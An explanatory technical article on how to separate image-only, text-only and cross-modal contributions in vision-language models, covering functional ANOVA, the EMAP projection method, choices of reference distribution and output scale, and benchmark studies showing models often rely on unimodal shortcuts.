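# Separating unimodal contributions from cross-modal interactions in vision-language models

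## What does it mean for a model to combine vision and language?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes an image and text as input and produces an output, such as an answer to a question about the image. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. The output may depend on the image, the text, or information that only the two together provide, and researchers use several families of methods to try to separate these contributions.

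*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the difficulty. A photograph shows a glass table, a glass bottle and a wine glass. Asked what the table is made of, a model correctly answers "glass", which it could have reached in two ways. The many glass objects in the picture could push it towards "glass" whatever the question was. Or it could use the word "table" in the question to find the table in the picture, and then identify the table's material. If the table were replaced with a wooden one and the bottle stayed where it was, only the second route would still give the right answer. The correct answer on the original photograph doesn't show which route the model took, and it may have taken both.

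A unimodal contribution is the part of an output that depends on only the image or only the text. The cross-modal interaction is the part that cannot be written as an image term plus a text term.

### Two tasks and three designs

The glass table example comes from visual question answering. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defines the open-ended form of this task, in which a model is given an image and a question in ordinary language and must produce an accurate answer in ordinary language. Its dataset contains about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Most answers are only a few words long, so a program can mark them. The other common task in this literature is image-text matching, where the model judges whether a caption belongs to an image, which in principle requires both inputs.

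Models differ in where they combine the two inputs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known dual encoder. One network turns the image into a vector, another turns the text into a vector, and neither receives the other's input. The score for a pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors multiplied by a learned scale. Training on 400 million image-text pairs raised this score for true pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones.

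Papers disagree about whether CLIP fuses vision and language. The survey *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that dual encoders perform no cross-modal fusion, while *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) classes the final multiplication of the two encoders' outputs as late fusion. Either way, CLIP's score is not the sum of an image term and a text term. Suppose CLIP scores two images high with their own captions and low with each other's. If every score were such a sum, the two matching scores would add up to the same total as the two swapped scores, because both totals would contain the same four terms. The matching total is higher, so CLIP's output contains a cross-modal interaction even though its encoders process the image and text separately until the last step.

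In LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019), the exchange between vision and language starts much earlier. An object detector picks out 36 objects in the image. Words and objects first pass through separate layers, then through five layers of cross-attention. In each cross-attention layer, the model compares each word's vector with every object's vector, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weighted sum of object vectors to update the word's vector. It updates the object vectors from the words in the same way. The vector for "table" can thus take in features of the particular table in the photograph. For image-text matching, one of the training tasks, Tan and Bansal replaced the sentence with one from another image half the time and trained the model to detect the mismatch. Much of the early work on separating unimodal contributions from cross-modal interactions used LXMERT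 as its test case.

The standard design today feeds the image to a large language model more or less as if it were text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA model, uses the simplest version, in which a learned matrix converts the features from CLIP's image encoder into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors. These image tokens and the text tokens form one sequence, and the language model's ordinary layers combine information from both. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), the field has gradually converged on this design.

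Some variations in architecture matter for locating fusion. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also takes features from three depths of its vision encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so image information enters at several points. Other models, such as the 12-billion-parameter model in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), have no vision encoder and take in raw image patches. In the controlled comparison in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), an encoder-free model trailed one with an encoder on visual understanding, even after its language model was enlarged by the encoder's parameter count. Vision-only modules inside the early layers of the language model did about as well as a separate encoder. Designs like these may have no self-contained image module to examine, but methods that treat the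 whole model as a function of two inputs, without using its internals, still apply.

### Logits, masking and attribution

A question-answering model gives each candidate answer a raw score, called a logit. (A language model instead scores every possible next token.) The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentiated logits.

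Whether a method finds an interaction can depend on whether it works on logits or probabilities. Suppose "glass" competes only with "wood", whose logit stays at 0, and "glass" also starts at 0, which gives it a probability of 0.50. The image adds 2 to the logit of "glass" and the question adds 1, each regardless of the other. The image alone raises the probability to 0.88, the question alone to 0.73, and both together to 0.95. The two effects add up exactly in logits, but in probabilities the separate gains of 0.38 and 0.23 sum to 0.61, while the joint gain is only 0.45. A method that works on probabilities would therefore find an interaction that is absent in the logits.

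To learn how part of an input affects a model's output, researchers usually remove that part and run the model again. The model needs some input in every position, so in practice they mask the part by replacing it with a blank. Parcalabescu and Frank replace words with a special mask token and set the pixels of image patches to zero. The result is an attribution, a number for how much a word or patch raised or lowered the output. An attribution is always relative to the chosen blank, since black and grey patches are also images and may change the output differently.

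*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used way of computing attributions. LIME divides the input into parts, such as words for a text and patches of similar pixels for an image. It switches off random subsets of these parts and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts were on, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each part's coefficient is its attribution. LIME needs no access to the model's internals. However, Ribeiro et al. note that no linear fit will be faithful if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They also note that switching patches off cannot show why a model would label sepia-toned photographs "retro".

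In the glass photograph, LIME highlights both the table and the bottle. With the question held fixed, the weight on the table region combines what that region would contribute to the model's output under any question with what it contributes because the question mentions a table. Lyu and colleagues therefore split the output first and then apply LIME to each part.

### What accuracy leaves open

A cheaper test is to take the image away and see how far accuracy falls. Early results of this kind were embarrassing for the field. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, write that a method ignoring the image entirely had "broken" an early visual question answering challenge. The work they cite supports a somewhat weaker claim. Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, trained a small network to judge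 whether a proposed answer was correct, and tested it on Visual7W, a dataset with four answer options per question:

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy on Visual7W |
|---|---|---|
| Jabri and colleagues' network | answer options only | 52.9% |
| Recurrent network | question, image | 52.1% |
| Recurrent network with attention | question, image | 55.6% |
| Jabri and colleagues' network | answer options, question | 58.5% |
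| Strongest rival | question, image | 62.2% |
| Jabri and colleagues' network | answer options, question, image | 67.1% |

A model without the image beat two models that had it but lost to the best one. Jabri and his co-authors reported results on the VQA dataset itself only for the version with the image.

The cause lay in the data. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the original VQA dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and blindly answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. A model trained on such data can develop unimodal collapse, which means it relies on one modality when the task requires both. For example, it might answer "two" to every "How many" question.

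Goyal and colleagues built VQA 2.0 as a remedy. For each question and image, they showed crowd workers 24 similar images and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that uses only the question must give the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong. The accuracy of a question-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. The balancing was incomplete because workers found no suitable image for 22% of questions, and for about 9% the new image had the same answer as the old one. Comparing a model's answers within each pair also measures its use of the image more directly than accuracy does. One attention model, trained on the original data, gave identical answers to both images in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. After training on the balanced data, these figures were 49.4% and 17.7%.

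A model needs the image to answer both halves of such a pair correctly, but it doesn't need to combine the image with the question. A model that added an image score for "glass" to a question score for "glass" could get both halves right if the picture where "glass" is the correct answer contained more glass. Ruling this out takes at least two questions whose answers change in opposite directions between the pictures. If one picture has a glass table and a plastic bottle, and the other has a plastic table and a glass bottle, no sum of an image term and a text term can give the correct material for both objects in both pictures.

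Models can still answer many questions in current benchmarks without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models released in 2025 by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on six widely used benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. This ratio somewhat overstates how well they do without images, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, which *Mirage* describes as having four options per question, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and about 48% without. It therefore kept a little under half of its accuracy above the 25% expected from chance. Accuracy without images also depends on the prompt, and it dropped in most categories when the models were told that the image was missing and asked to guess. *Mirage* explicitly does not claim that models never use images.

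Their result concerns what text can achieve on a benchmark. It doesn't show what a model does when it has the image, and differences in accuracy don't show this reliably either. Parcalabescu and Frank describe two cases where the usual measure, accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it, fails. If the model misreads the image and answers wrongly, both terms are zero, so the measured importance of the image is zero even though the image caused the error. In a matching task, a model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will probably reject it again when the photograph is removed. Both answers count as correct, so the measured importance of the image is again zero.

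Accuracy is also a coarse measure. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) found that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens barely lowered open models' scores on a common benchmark, but that the models' internal support for the right answer could weaken while the answer stayed the same. This is one reason most of the methods that follow use logits or probabilities instead of accuracy.

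### Form, credit and information

The question "Does the model combine image and text?" can mean at least three things, and papers in this area do not always specify which one they address.

Combining vision and language can be defined by the form of the function a model computes. In Hessel and Lee's terms, a model with output f(v, t) for image v and text t is additive if f(v, t) = g(v) + h(t) for some functions g and h, and interactive if no such pair exists. Projection methods find the additive function closest to the model and analyze the difference between the two.

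Asking how a model combines vision and language can mean asking how much each word, image patch, or whole modality contributed to a given output. LIME estimates such contributions, as do scores based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

The question can also be about how much information the image alone, the text alone, and only the two together give about the output over a whole dataset. Partial information decomposition is the main tool for measuring this, and its results depend on how often each input occurs as well as on the model.

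The credit assigned to the image and the text does not by itself show whether a model combines them additively or interactively. For example, two toy models each receive one cue from the image and one from the text, and each cue is either present or absent. Model A is additive and adds 0.5 to its output for every cue present. Model B is interactive and outputs 1 if both cues are present and 0 otherwise. When both cues are present, each model outputs 1, and any rule that divides this equally between interchangeable parts credits 0.5 to the image and 0.5 to the text in both cases.

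If each cue is present half the time, independently of the other, then in model A the image cue alone carries half a bit of information about the output, and so does the text cue, but together they carry one and a half bits. So at least half a bit is available only from both cues together. Information theorists call this synergy, and model A has it without any cross-modal interaction.

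## How can an output be split into an image part, a text part and an interaction?

Let f(t, v) be the logit that a model gives to one particular answer when it receives text t and image v. The split writes this logit as a sum of four terms:

f(t, v) = c + g(t) + h(v) + r(t, v)

The constant c is the same for every input, g(t) is the text term, h(v) is the image term, and r(t, v) is the interaction. This equation has infinitely many solutions, because r can make up the difference for any choice of c, g and h. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan et al., 2019) shows that contradictory descriptions can therefore fit the same model. For example, the interactive toy model from before outputs 1 only if its text cue and image cue are both present. One description gives neither cue any effect of its own and adds 1 when both are present. Another adds 1 for each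 cue and subtracts 1 when at least one is present. Both give the same outputs, but the interaction is positive in the first description and negative in the second.

### Zero averages make the split unique

The usual remedy is to require every term except the constant to average to zero. The text term must average to zero over all texts, and the image term over all images. The interaction must average to zero over all images for each text, and over all texts for each image. For now, these averages cover every pairing of a text with an image.

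The conditions fix the terms one after another. If we average both sides over all texts and images, g, h and r drop out, so c is the overall mean. If we hold one text fixed and average over the images, h and r drop out, so the average output for that text is c + g(t). Subtracting c gives the text term. The image term follows in the same way, and the interaction is what remains:

r(t, v) = f(t, v) − (average for t) − (average for v) + (overall mean)

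Each step has only one possible result, so the split is unique. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) gives this argument for functions of any number of inputs.

A small example has two questions and two photographs. Question t1 is "What is the table made of?" and t2 is "What is on the table?" Photograph v1 shows a glass table and v2 a wooden one, each with a wine glass on it. The model's logits for the answer "glass" are:

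| | v1 (glass table) | v2 (wooden table) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 (made of?) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| t2 (what is on it?) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The constant is 1.5. The text term for t1 is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the image term for v1 is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. The constant and these two terms add up to 3 for the pair (t1, v1). The model's logit is 4, so the interaction is 4 − 3 = 1. The interactions in the other three cells are −1 for (t1, v2), −1 for (t2, v1) and 1 for (t2, v2), so every row and column of interactions sums to zero.

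In the second row, v1 has an image term of 1, even though swapping the photographs doesn't change the logit when the question is t2. The image term is an average over both questions, and for t2 the interaction of −1 cancels it. An image term therefore may not reflect how the image affects the logit for a particular question.

Statisticians call this split the functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) traces analysis of variance from Fisher and Mackenzie's 1923 work on tables of experimental factors to Hoeffding's 1948 extension to functions. Sobol′ reached the same decomposition by a different route in 1969. The zero averages also make the variances of the terms add up, which gives the method its name. Over the four cells above, the logit has a variance of 2.25, of which 0.25 comes from the text term, 1 from the image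 term and 1 from the interaction. Sobol′ calls each term's share of the total a sensitivity index, which here is 11% for text, 44% for the image and 44% for the interaction.

### The EMAP algorithm

In 2004 the statistician Giles Hooker gave a general method for projecting a function onto simpler ones with a chosen ANOVA structure. Hessel and Lee adapted it to models with an image input, a text input and many possible answers. They called the result empirical multimodally-additive function projection, or EMAP. It needs a trained model and a dataset of N image-text pairs, and it has no settings to tune:

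1. Run the model on all N × N pairings of a text with an image, including those that do not occur in the dataset, and store the logits.
2. Average all N² logits to get the grand mean.
3. Average the logits of each text over all images, and the logits of each image over all texts.
4. For each original pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the grand mean.

EMAP projects each answer's logit separately. The answer with the highest projected logit is the one the model would give without its cross-modal interactions, and researchers can compare the accuracy of these answers with that of the full model.

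The minus sign in the last step is easy to get wrong, because Equation 3 in Hessel and Lee's paper has a plus before the mean, while their Algorithm 1, proof and worked example all subtract it. Subtraction is correct, since the text's average and the image's average each include the grand mean, so their sum counts it twice. With a plus, the prediction for (t1, v1) would be 6 instead of 3. The mistake could also change the model's answers, because it adds twice each answer's mean logit to that answer's score, and some answers have higher mean logits than others.

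EMAP's predictions are the closest additive approximation to the model. Of all functions that add a text term to an image term, they have the smallest sum of squared differences from the model's logits over the N² pairings. Hessel and Lee prove this with calculus, but a shorter proof uses the fact that the interactions average zero over each row and column. Any additive function differs from EMAP's prediction for text i and image j by some amount a_i + b_j. Its squared error equals EMAP's squared error plus the sum of all the (a_i + b_j)². The cross terms vanish because each a_i multiplies the sum of a row of interactions and each b_j multiplies the sum of a column, and these sums are all zero. The function's error is therefore larger than EMAP's unless every a_i + b_j is zero, so EMAP's predictions are the only ones with the smallest error.

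In the example, EMAP is off by 1 on each of the four logits, so its total squared error is 4. Another additive function could match the first three logits (4, 0 and 1) exactly, but its fourth value would then have to be −3. The true value is 1, so the total squared error would be 16.

The approximation is the closest fit over all pairings of images and texts, most of which are mismatched. Fitting only the N original pairs would be trivial if each text and each image occurred only once, because a "text term" equal to the model's output for that text's own pair would reproduce all N logits exactly, for any model.

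The number of model runs EMAP needs grows with the square of the dataset size, so an evaluation set of 10,000 pairs takes 100 million runs. When the full set would take too much compute, Hessel and Lee suggest repeating EMAP on random samples of about 500 pairs, at 250,000 runs each. They used 15 such samples for LXMERT on VQA 2.0, or 3.75 million runs. EMAP takes far less compute for a dual encoder such as CLIP, which can encode each image and each text once and then only has to compare the N² pairs of vectors.

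### The size of the interaction depends on the reference distribution

The split averages over a collection of texts and images called the reference distribution, so changing that distribution can change the split even when the model and its four logits stay the same. Suppose v2 is three times as common as v1 and the questions remain equally common. The average for t1 is now ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 0 = 1, the average for t2 is still 1, and the overall mean is 1. The average for v1 is still 2.5. The additive prediction for (t1, v1) is therefore 1 + 2.5 − 1 = 2.5, and the interaction rises from 1 to 1.5. The text term for t1 becomes zero because both questions now have the same average.

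A rearrangement of the formula for r shows what changed. The interaction at (t, v) is the average, over reference texts t′ and reference images v′, of the mixed difference:

f(t, v) − f(t, v′) − f(t′, v) + f(t′, v′)

The mixed difference is the same comparison of matching and swapped totals that showed an interaction in CLIP's scores. For (t1, v1), it is 4 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 4 when the reference pair is (t2, v2). It is zero for the other three reference pairs because each shares a text or an image with (t1, v1). With equal frequencies, (t2, v2) comes up a quarter of the time, so the average is 1. If v2 is three times as common as v1, (t2, v2) comes up three eighths of the time and the average rises to 1.5.

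Masking fits the same scheme. If v2 were a blank image and t2 an empty question, that pair could be the whole reference distribution, and the interaction at (t1, v1) would be the full mixed difference of 4. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, call this the baseline version of functional ANOVA. It needs only four model runs for a pair, but the result depends on the chosen blanks, just as attributions do.

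The size of the interaction also depends on the number of pairs in the dataset. An idealized matching model would score every true pair 1 and every mismatched pair 0. With N pairs, every text average, every image average and the grand mean would equal 1/N, so EMAP would predict 1/N for each true pair, leaving an interaction of 1 − 1/N. That is 0.5 for two pairs and 0.998 for 500.

Whether an interaction exists depends less on the reference distribution than its size does. If every mixed difference is zero, the interaction is zero under any of these reference distributions. If some mixed difference is not zero, the interaction is nonzero for at least one text-image pair under every reference distribution that pairs texts and images independently and gives each of them some weight. The size of the interaction has meaning only relative to a reference distribution, so sizes measured on different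 datasets are not directly comparable.

The same issue arises outside vision and language. Lengerich and colleagues used three estimates of the data distribution to decompose a model that imitates COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending. The strength of individual variables' effects varied significantly across the three estimates. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) addresses the case where an analyst has several candidate distributions and therefore several decompositions. Assigning each distribution a prior probability yields a single decomposition.

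### The size of the interaction depends on the output scale

Effects that add up in logits may not add up in probabilities, as the earlier example of "glass" and "wood" showed. The choice of scale can also change the sign of an interaction. If a logit starts at 0 and two cues each add 2, its values with neither cue, the first, the second and both are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The mixed difference is 0. For a yes-or-no question, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts these logits to "yes" probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and the mixed difference is about −0.28. If the model instead answers "yes" only when the logit exceeds 3, and we score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the mixed difference is +1.

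Changing the scale of an output can create or remove interactions between its inputs. Owen, Dick and Chen (2013) explain in *Higher order Sobol' indices* that squaring a sum of one-variable functions creates interactions between pairs of variables, and that applying a threshold can create interactions of every order. Lengerich and colleagues give an example of removing an interaction. The product of two positive numbers contains an interaction, but its logarithm is the sum of the two numbers' logarithms and contains none.

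EMAP works on logits by convention. The choice is reasonable because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale, and it makes an additive model less limited than it sounds. Hessel and Lee count 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one binary text feature and one binary image feature. Additive scores are enough for 14 of them, including "both present" and "at least one present", but not for "exactly one present" or its opposite.

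Additive logits generally give non-additive log-probabilities, because a log-probability is a logit minus a normalizing term that depends on the text and the image together. In the example with logits 0, 2, 2 and 4, the log-probabilities of "yes" have a mixed difference of about −0.46. The difference between two answers' log-probabilities avoids this problem, because the normalizing term cancels and leaves the difference between their logits.

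### All images, or only plausible ones?

EMAP uses marginal averaging, which pairs each text with every image in the dataset and gives the model's logit for each pair equal weight. The question "What is the table made of?" may therefore be paired with a photograph of a beach. Conditional averaging instead averages the logits for each text only over images likely to accompany it, and for each image only over texts likely to accompany it. The two methods agree when texts and images are independent, but they are not independent in real datasets.

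In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal averaging on causal grounds. They treat a model's inputs as the causes of its output. To find the effect of one input, one should set it to a value and leave the others at their usual distribution, as in an experiment. If one only observes the input's value, the expected distribution of the others changes too, which mixes in their effects.

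Their example is a function that returns the first of two binary inputs, say a text cue, and ignores the second, say an image cue. In the data the two cues are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. Learning that the image cue is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so conditional averaging gives the image a term of 0.5 although the model never uses it. The text also gets 0.5. With the constant of 0.5, these terms add up to 1.5, so an interaction of −0.5 is needed to bring the total down to the true output of 1. With marginal averaging, the image term and the interaction are both 0.

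The problem also arises when inputs are not perfectly matched. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows that conditional averaging produces an interaction term even for a weighted sum of two correlated normal variables. This is a serious defect when testing whether a model combines its inputs additively, because the method can produce an interaction term for a model that has no interaction.

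The argument for conditional averaging is that marginal averaging relies on inputs the model would never receive. With 500 different image-text pairs, the average for each text uses 500 images, 499 of which belong to other texts. Training may have done little to determine the model's logits for these mismatched pairs, and experiments are needed to show whether this distorts results in practice. Hooker warned more generally in 2007 that common diagnostics can put too much emphasis on a function's behavior in regions of very low probability. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland made a similar argument in risk management, where unrealistic combinations of inputs produced implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

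*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither marginal nor conditional averaging is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. Marginal averaging describes the function the model computes, while conditional averaging describes what one can predict about the output from one input, given how inputs occur together. Cross-modal interaction is a property of the function, so marginal averaging is the appropriate choice here. Hessel and Lee also chose it, citing Hooker and the statistician Jerome Friedman.

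### Decompositions for dependent inputs

Hooker's 2007 generalized functional ANOVA is meant to avoid both problems. It weights each pairing by how often it occurs, so implausible pairings have little effect. It then fits the text and image terms together by least squares, whereas conditional averaging computes them separately. The interaction is the remainder, which must average to zero for each text and each image when pairings are weighted by their real frequencies. An additive function leaves no remainder, so its interaction is zero.

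The methods can give quite different results for the 2 × 2 table. Suppose t1 usually comes with v1 and t2 with v2, so that these two pairs each have a probability of 0.4 and the other two each have 0.1. The conditional average is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 for t1 and 3.4 for v1, and the overall mean is 2.1. The prediction for (t1, v1) is 3.2 + 3.4 − 2.1 = 4.5, so the interaction is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. The last column below shows each method's result for an additive table with logits 3, 1, 2 and 0, which are EMAP's predictions for the original table.

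| Method | Interaction at (t1, v1), original table | Interaction at (t1, v1), additive table |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal averaging (EMAP) | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional averaging | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | 0.4 | 0 |

Conditional averaging reverses the sign of the interaction in the original table and produces one in the additive table, which has none. The generalized version correctly gives no interaction for the additive table, but it gives a smaller interaction than EMAP does for the original table. If the probability of each mismatched pair falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the generalized interaction at (t1, v1) falls from 0.4 to 0.04, although the model is unchanged. This happens because an additive function can then fit the common pairs almost perfectly, with nearly all of its error in the rare ones.

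In the extreme case, each text occurs with only one image and each image with only one text. Every model is then additive on the observed pairs, and the data cannot determine how to divide its output between text and image. *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs through a generalization of Hoeffding's decomposition* (2023) excludes such cases by assumption. It proves that a unique decomposition exists if no input is perfectly determined by the others and the statistical dependence is not degenerate. A captioning dataset with one caption per photograph violates the first condition.

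For finite tables, Lengerich and colleagues compute the generalized split by repeatedly moving the weighted row and column averages out of the interaction until those averages are all zero. With equal weights, one pass is enough and uses the same arithmetic as EMAP.

Newer work gives explicit formulas. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) builds the terms for inputs with finitely many values by solving a system of linear equations. The solution is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination of values has a positive probability. According to the paper, solving exactly over the full table is practical up to about 10,000 combinations. If each text and each image counts as one value, 100 texts and 100 images reach that limit. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction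 to continuous inputs, provided every combination has a probability density above some fixed minimum.

Image-text datasets rarely meet these conditions, because most texts never occur with most images. To use the generalized split on them, a researcher would first have to estimate how plausible each unobserved pairing is. EMAP needs no such estimate because it weights all pairings equally, so the question about the table counts as much with the image of the beach as with the image of the table.

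## Do models that can combine image and text gain accuracy by doing so?

Interactions between image and text in a model's logits may leave its answers unchanged, or change them without improving accuracy. EMAP tests whether the interactions help by comparing a trained model's accuracy with that of its additive projection on the same data. Hessel and Lee first tried this comparison on tasks that require an interaction, then on tasks taken from social media.

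### Tasks that require an interaction

For the first task, which was synthetic, Hessel and Lee drew pairs of random vectors, one standing for the image and one for the text. They labeled each pair by the sign of its dot product, leaving out pairs whose dot product was close to zero. They then used random matrices to turn the two vectors into inputs of 2,000 and 1,000 dimensions. The label depends on the direction of one vector relative to the other, so neither vector alone gives any information about it.

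A linear model, which is additive, scored 52.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A kernel machine that can multiply features together scored 99.6%, and a small neural network scored 99.0%. The projections of these two models scored 49.4% and 53.8%. Projection removes nearly everything here because each image vector has a positive dot product with about half the text vectors and a negative one with the rest, so averaging over all texts gives every image about the same logit.

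The next test used LXMERT on VQA 2.0 and on GQA, another question-answering dataset whose creators balanced it against unimodal shortcuts:

| Dataset | LXMERT | Projection of LXMERT | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Removing LXMERT's cross-modal interactions lowers its accuracy by about 30 points on VQA 2.0 and 19 on GQA. A model trained from the start to be additive might lose less, because EMAP fits LXMERT's logits rather than the correct answers. Text-only recurrent networks scored 44.3% on the full VQA 2.0 test set and 41.1% on GQA's, slightly more than LXMERT's projections, which also used the image.

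### Seven tasks from social media

Hessel and Lee then tested models on seven datasets of real posts, which were not balanced to force an interaction between image and text. Their additive model was a linear classifier on features from pretrained image and text networks. The interactive models were a kernel machine, a neural network and two versions of LXMERT. The table gives the best interactive model for each task. AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and F1 combines precision and recall.

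| Task | Metric | Linear model | Best interactive model | Its projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of an Instagram post (I-INT) | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Image-caption relation, Instagram (I-SEM) | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Image-caption relation, Instagram (I-CTX) | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Image-text relation, Twitter (T-VIS) | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Popularity on Reddit (R-POP) | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
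| Sentiment, Twitter (T-ST1) | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Sentiment, Twitter (T-ST2) | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

On six of the seven tasks, projection lowers the score by at most 0.2 points. On T-VIS, it lowers the score by 2.4 points, which eliminates the interactive model's lead over the linear one. In this task, a model must predict whether the image shows what the tweet describes and whether the image adds to the meaning. In one example, a tweet mentions a dog's eyebrows. The full model correctly classifies the photograph as showing what the text describes, but the projection does not. Hessel and Lee suggest that the eyebrows may be hard to find in the photograph without the caption as a prompt.

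A model can outperform a linear one while gaining little from combining image and text, although the improvement is usually credited to that combination. On T-ST2, the kernel machine beats the linear model by 4.8 points, and its projection keeps all but 0.2 of those points. A kernel machine can multiply features within one modality as well as across the two. Products within one modality survive the projection, so they can account for nearly all of the gain. Comparisons between models can also mislead because, as Sim and colleagues note, adding an image input to a language model adds trainable parameters, which might improve its performance even if the image is irrelevant.

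A model and its projection could have similar accuracy but give many different answers, if the changes cancel out. Hessel and Lee therefore counted how often the two chose the same label. On the six tasks, they did so in more than 95% of cases. On the Reddit task, projecting LXMERT changed 3.7% of its predictions, while retraining it with a different random seed changed 12.4%. Even on T-VIS, retraining changed more predictions than projection did, but it lowered the F1 score by only 0.2, and projection's changes were more often for the worse.

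Hessel and Lee recommend that papers on multimodal classification report the performance of five things:

1. a constant or random predictor;
2. the strongest possible image-only and text-only models;
3. the strongest possible additive model;
4. the strongest possible interactive model;
5. the EMAP projection of that interactive model.

Only the fifth item isolates what the best model gains from its cross-modal interactions, because the other comparisons all involve models that differ in more than one way.

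### Are most tasks additive, then?

Hessel and Lee reject this conclusion. EMAP describes particular models on particular datasets, and additive functions can do much less than these results might suggest. To show this, they used logic circuits that take yes-or-no features of a text and an image and return "yes" or "no". With one text feature and one image feature, additive scores fail only on XOR (exactly one feature is present) and its opposite, XNOR. With three of each, Hessel and Lee sampled over 5 million random circuits, and additive scores could not reproduce any of them.

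An additive model, which sums a text score and an image score, can reproduce only a small share of the possible tables of yes-or-no answers to text-image pairs. If the model answers "yes" whenever the sum passes a threshold, a text with a higher score can only add images to the set that gets a "yes". The model can reproduce a table only if these sets are nested, meaning that for any two texts, one text's "yes" images include all of the other's. With two binary features on each side, there are four possible texts and four possible images, and 6,902 of the 65,536 possible tables are nested, or about one in ten. With three features on each side, about one in 67 million are nested.

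The random circuits show that additive models fail at most conceivable tasks, but they don't show how many of the tasks people care about are among them. Sentiment may be close to nested, because a cheerful caption makes "positive" more likely with almost any photograph. "Is the table made of glass?" and "Is the bottle made of glass?" are not nested, because for each question there are photographs where its answer is yes and the other's is no.

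Hessel and Lee offer three hypotheses for why interactive models gained so little from interactions on the social-media tasks. One is that these tasks do not require complex reasoning across modalities, though they point out that this would not explain why a model performs worse than humans. A dataset's creators can also often defeat a unimodal or additive model by adding a few carefully chosen examples, so good results on the original data may not show that a model has the ability the task was meant to test.

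Learning interactions may also take more data than these datasets contain. The Reddit results count somewhat against this. That dataset was by far the largest, with about 87,000 image-text pairs, and projection still lowered the score by only 0.1 points. Finally, the image and text encoders may have been too weak. A model that can't recognize an object in a photograph can't learn how that object changes the meaning of a caption. If so, models with stronger encoders should lose more under projection.

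Encoders have improved greatly since 2020, but nobody appears to have published EMAP results for a current large vision-language model. One obstacle is the number of runs EMAP requires. Another is that EMAP averages the logit of one answer over many questions, but in multiple-choice benchmarks "B" stands for a different answer in each question. Yes-or-no benchmarks avoid the second problem, so researchers could run EMAP on them with any open model.

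### Shuffling images and questions

The closest modern counterpart is *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, by Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025). They tested 23 multiple-choice benchmarks with a majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models from 2024, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. They replaced each image with a random one from the same benchmark, separately did the same with the questions, and compared the accuracies with a baseline in which both were random. Shuffling gives the model a real image, whereas masking would give it a blank one. The method measures accuracy but, unlike EMAP, does not separate additive from interactive use of the two inputs.

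Only four of the benchmarks (MME, POPE, COCO and V\*) were hard for the models when either input was wrong. With the right question and a random image, accuracy was 35 points above the random baseline on AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams, and 26 points above it on GQA. With the right image and a random question, it was 41 points above the baseline on MMBench, a general benchmark. Madaan and colleagues conclude that attempts to remove text shortcuts have often introduced image shortcuts instead.

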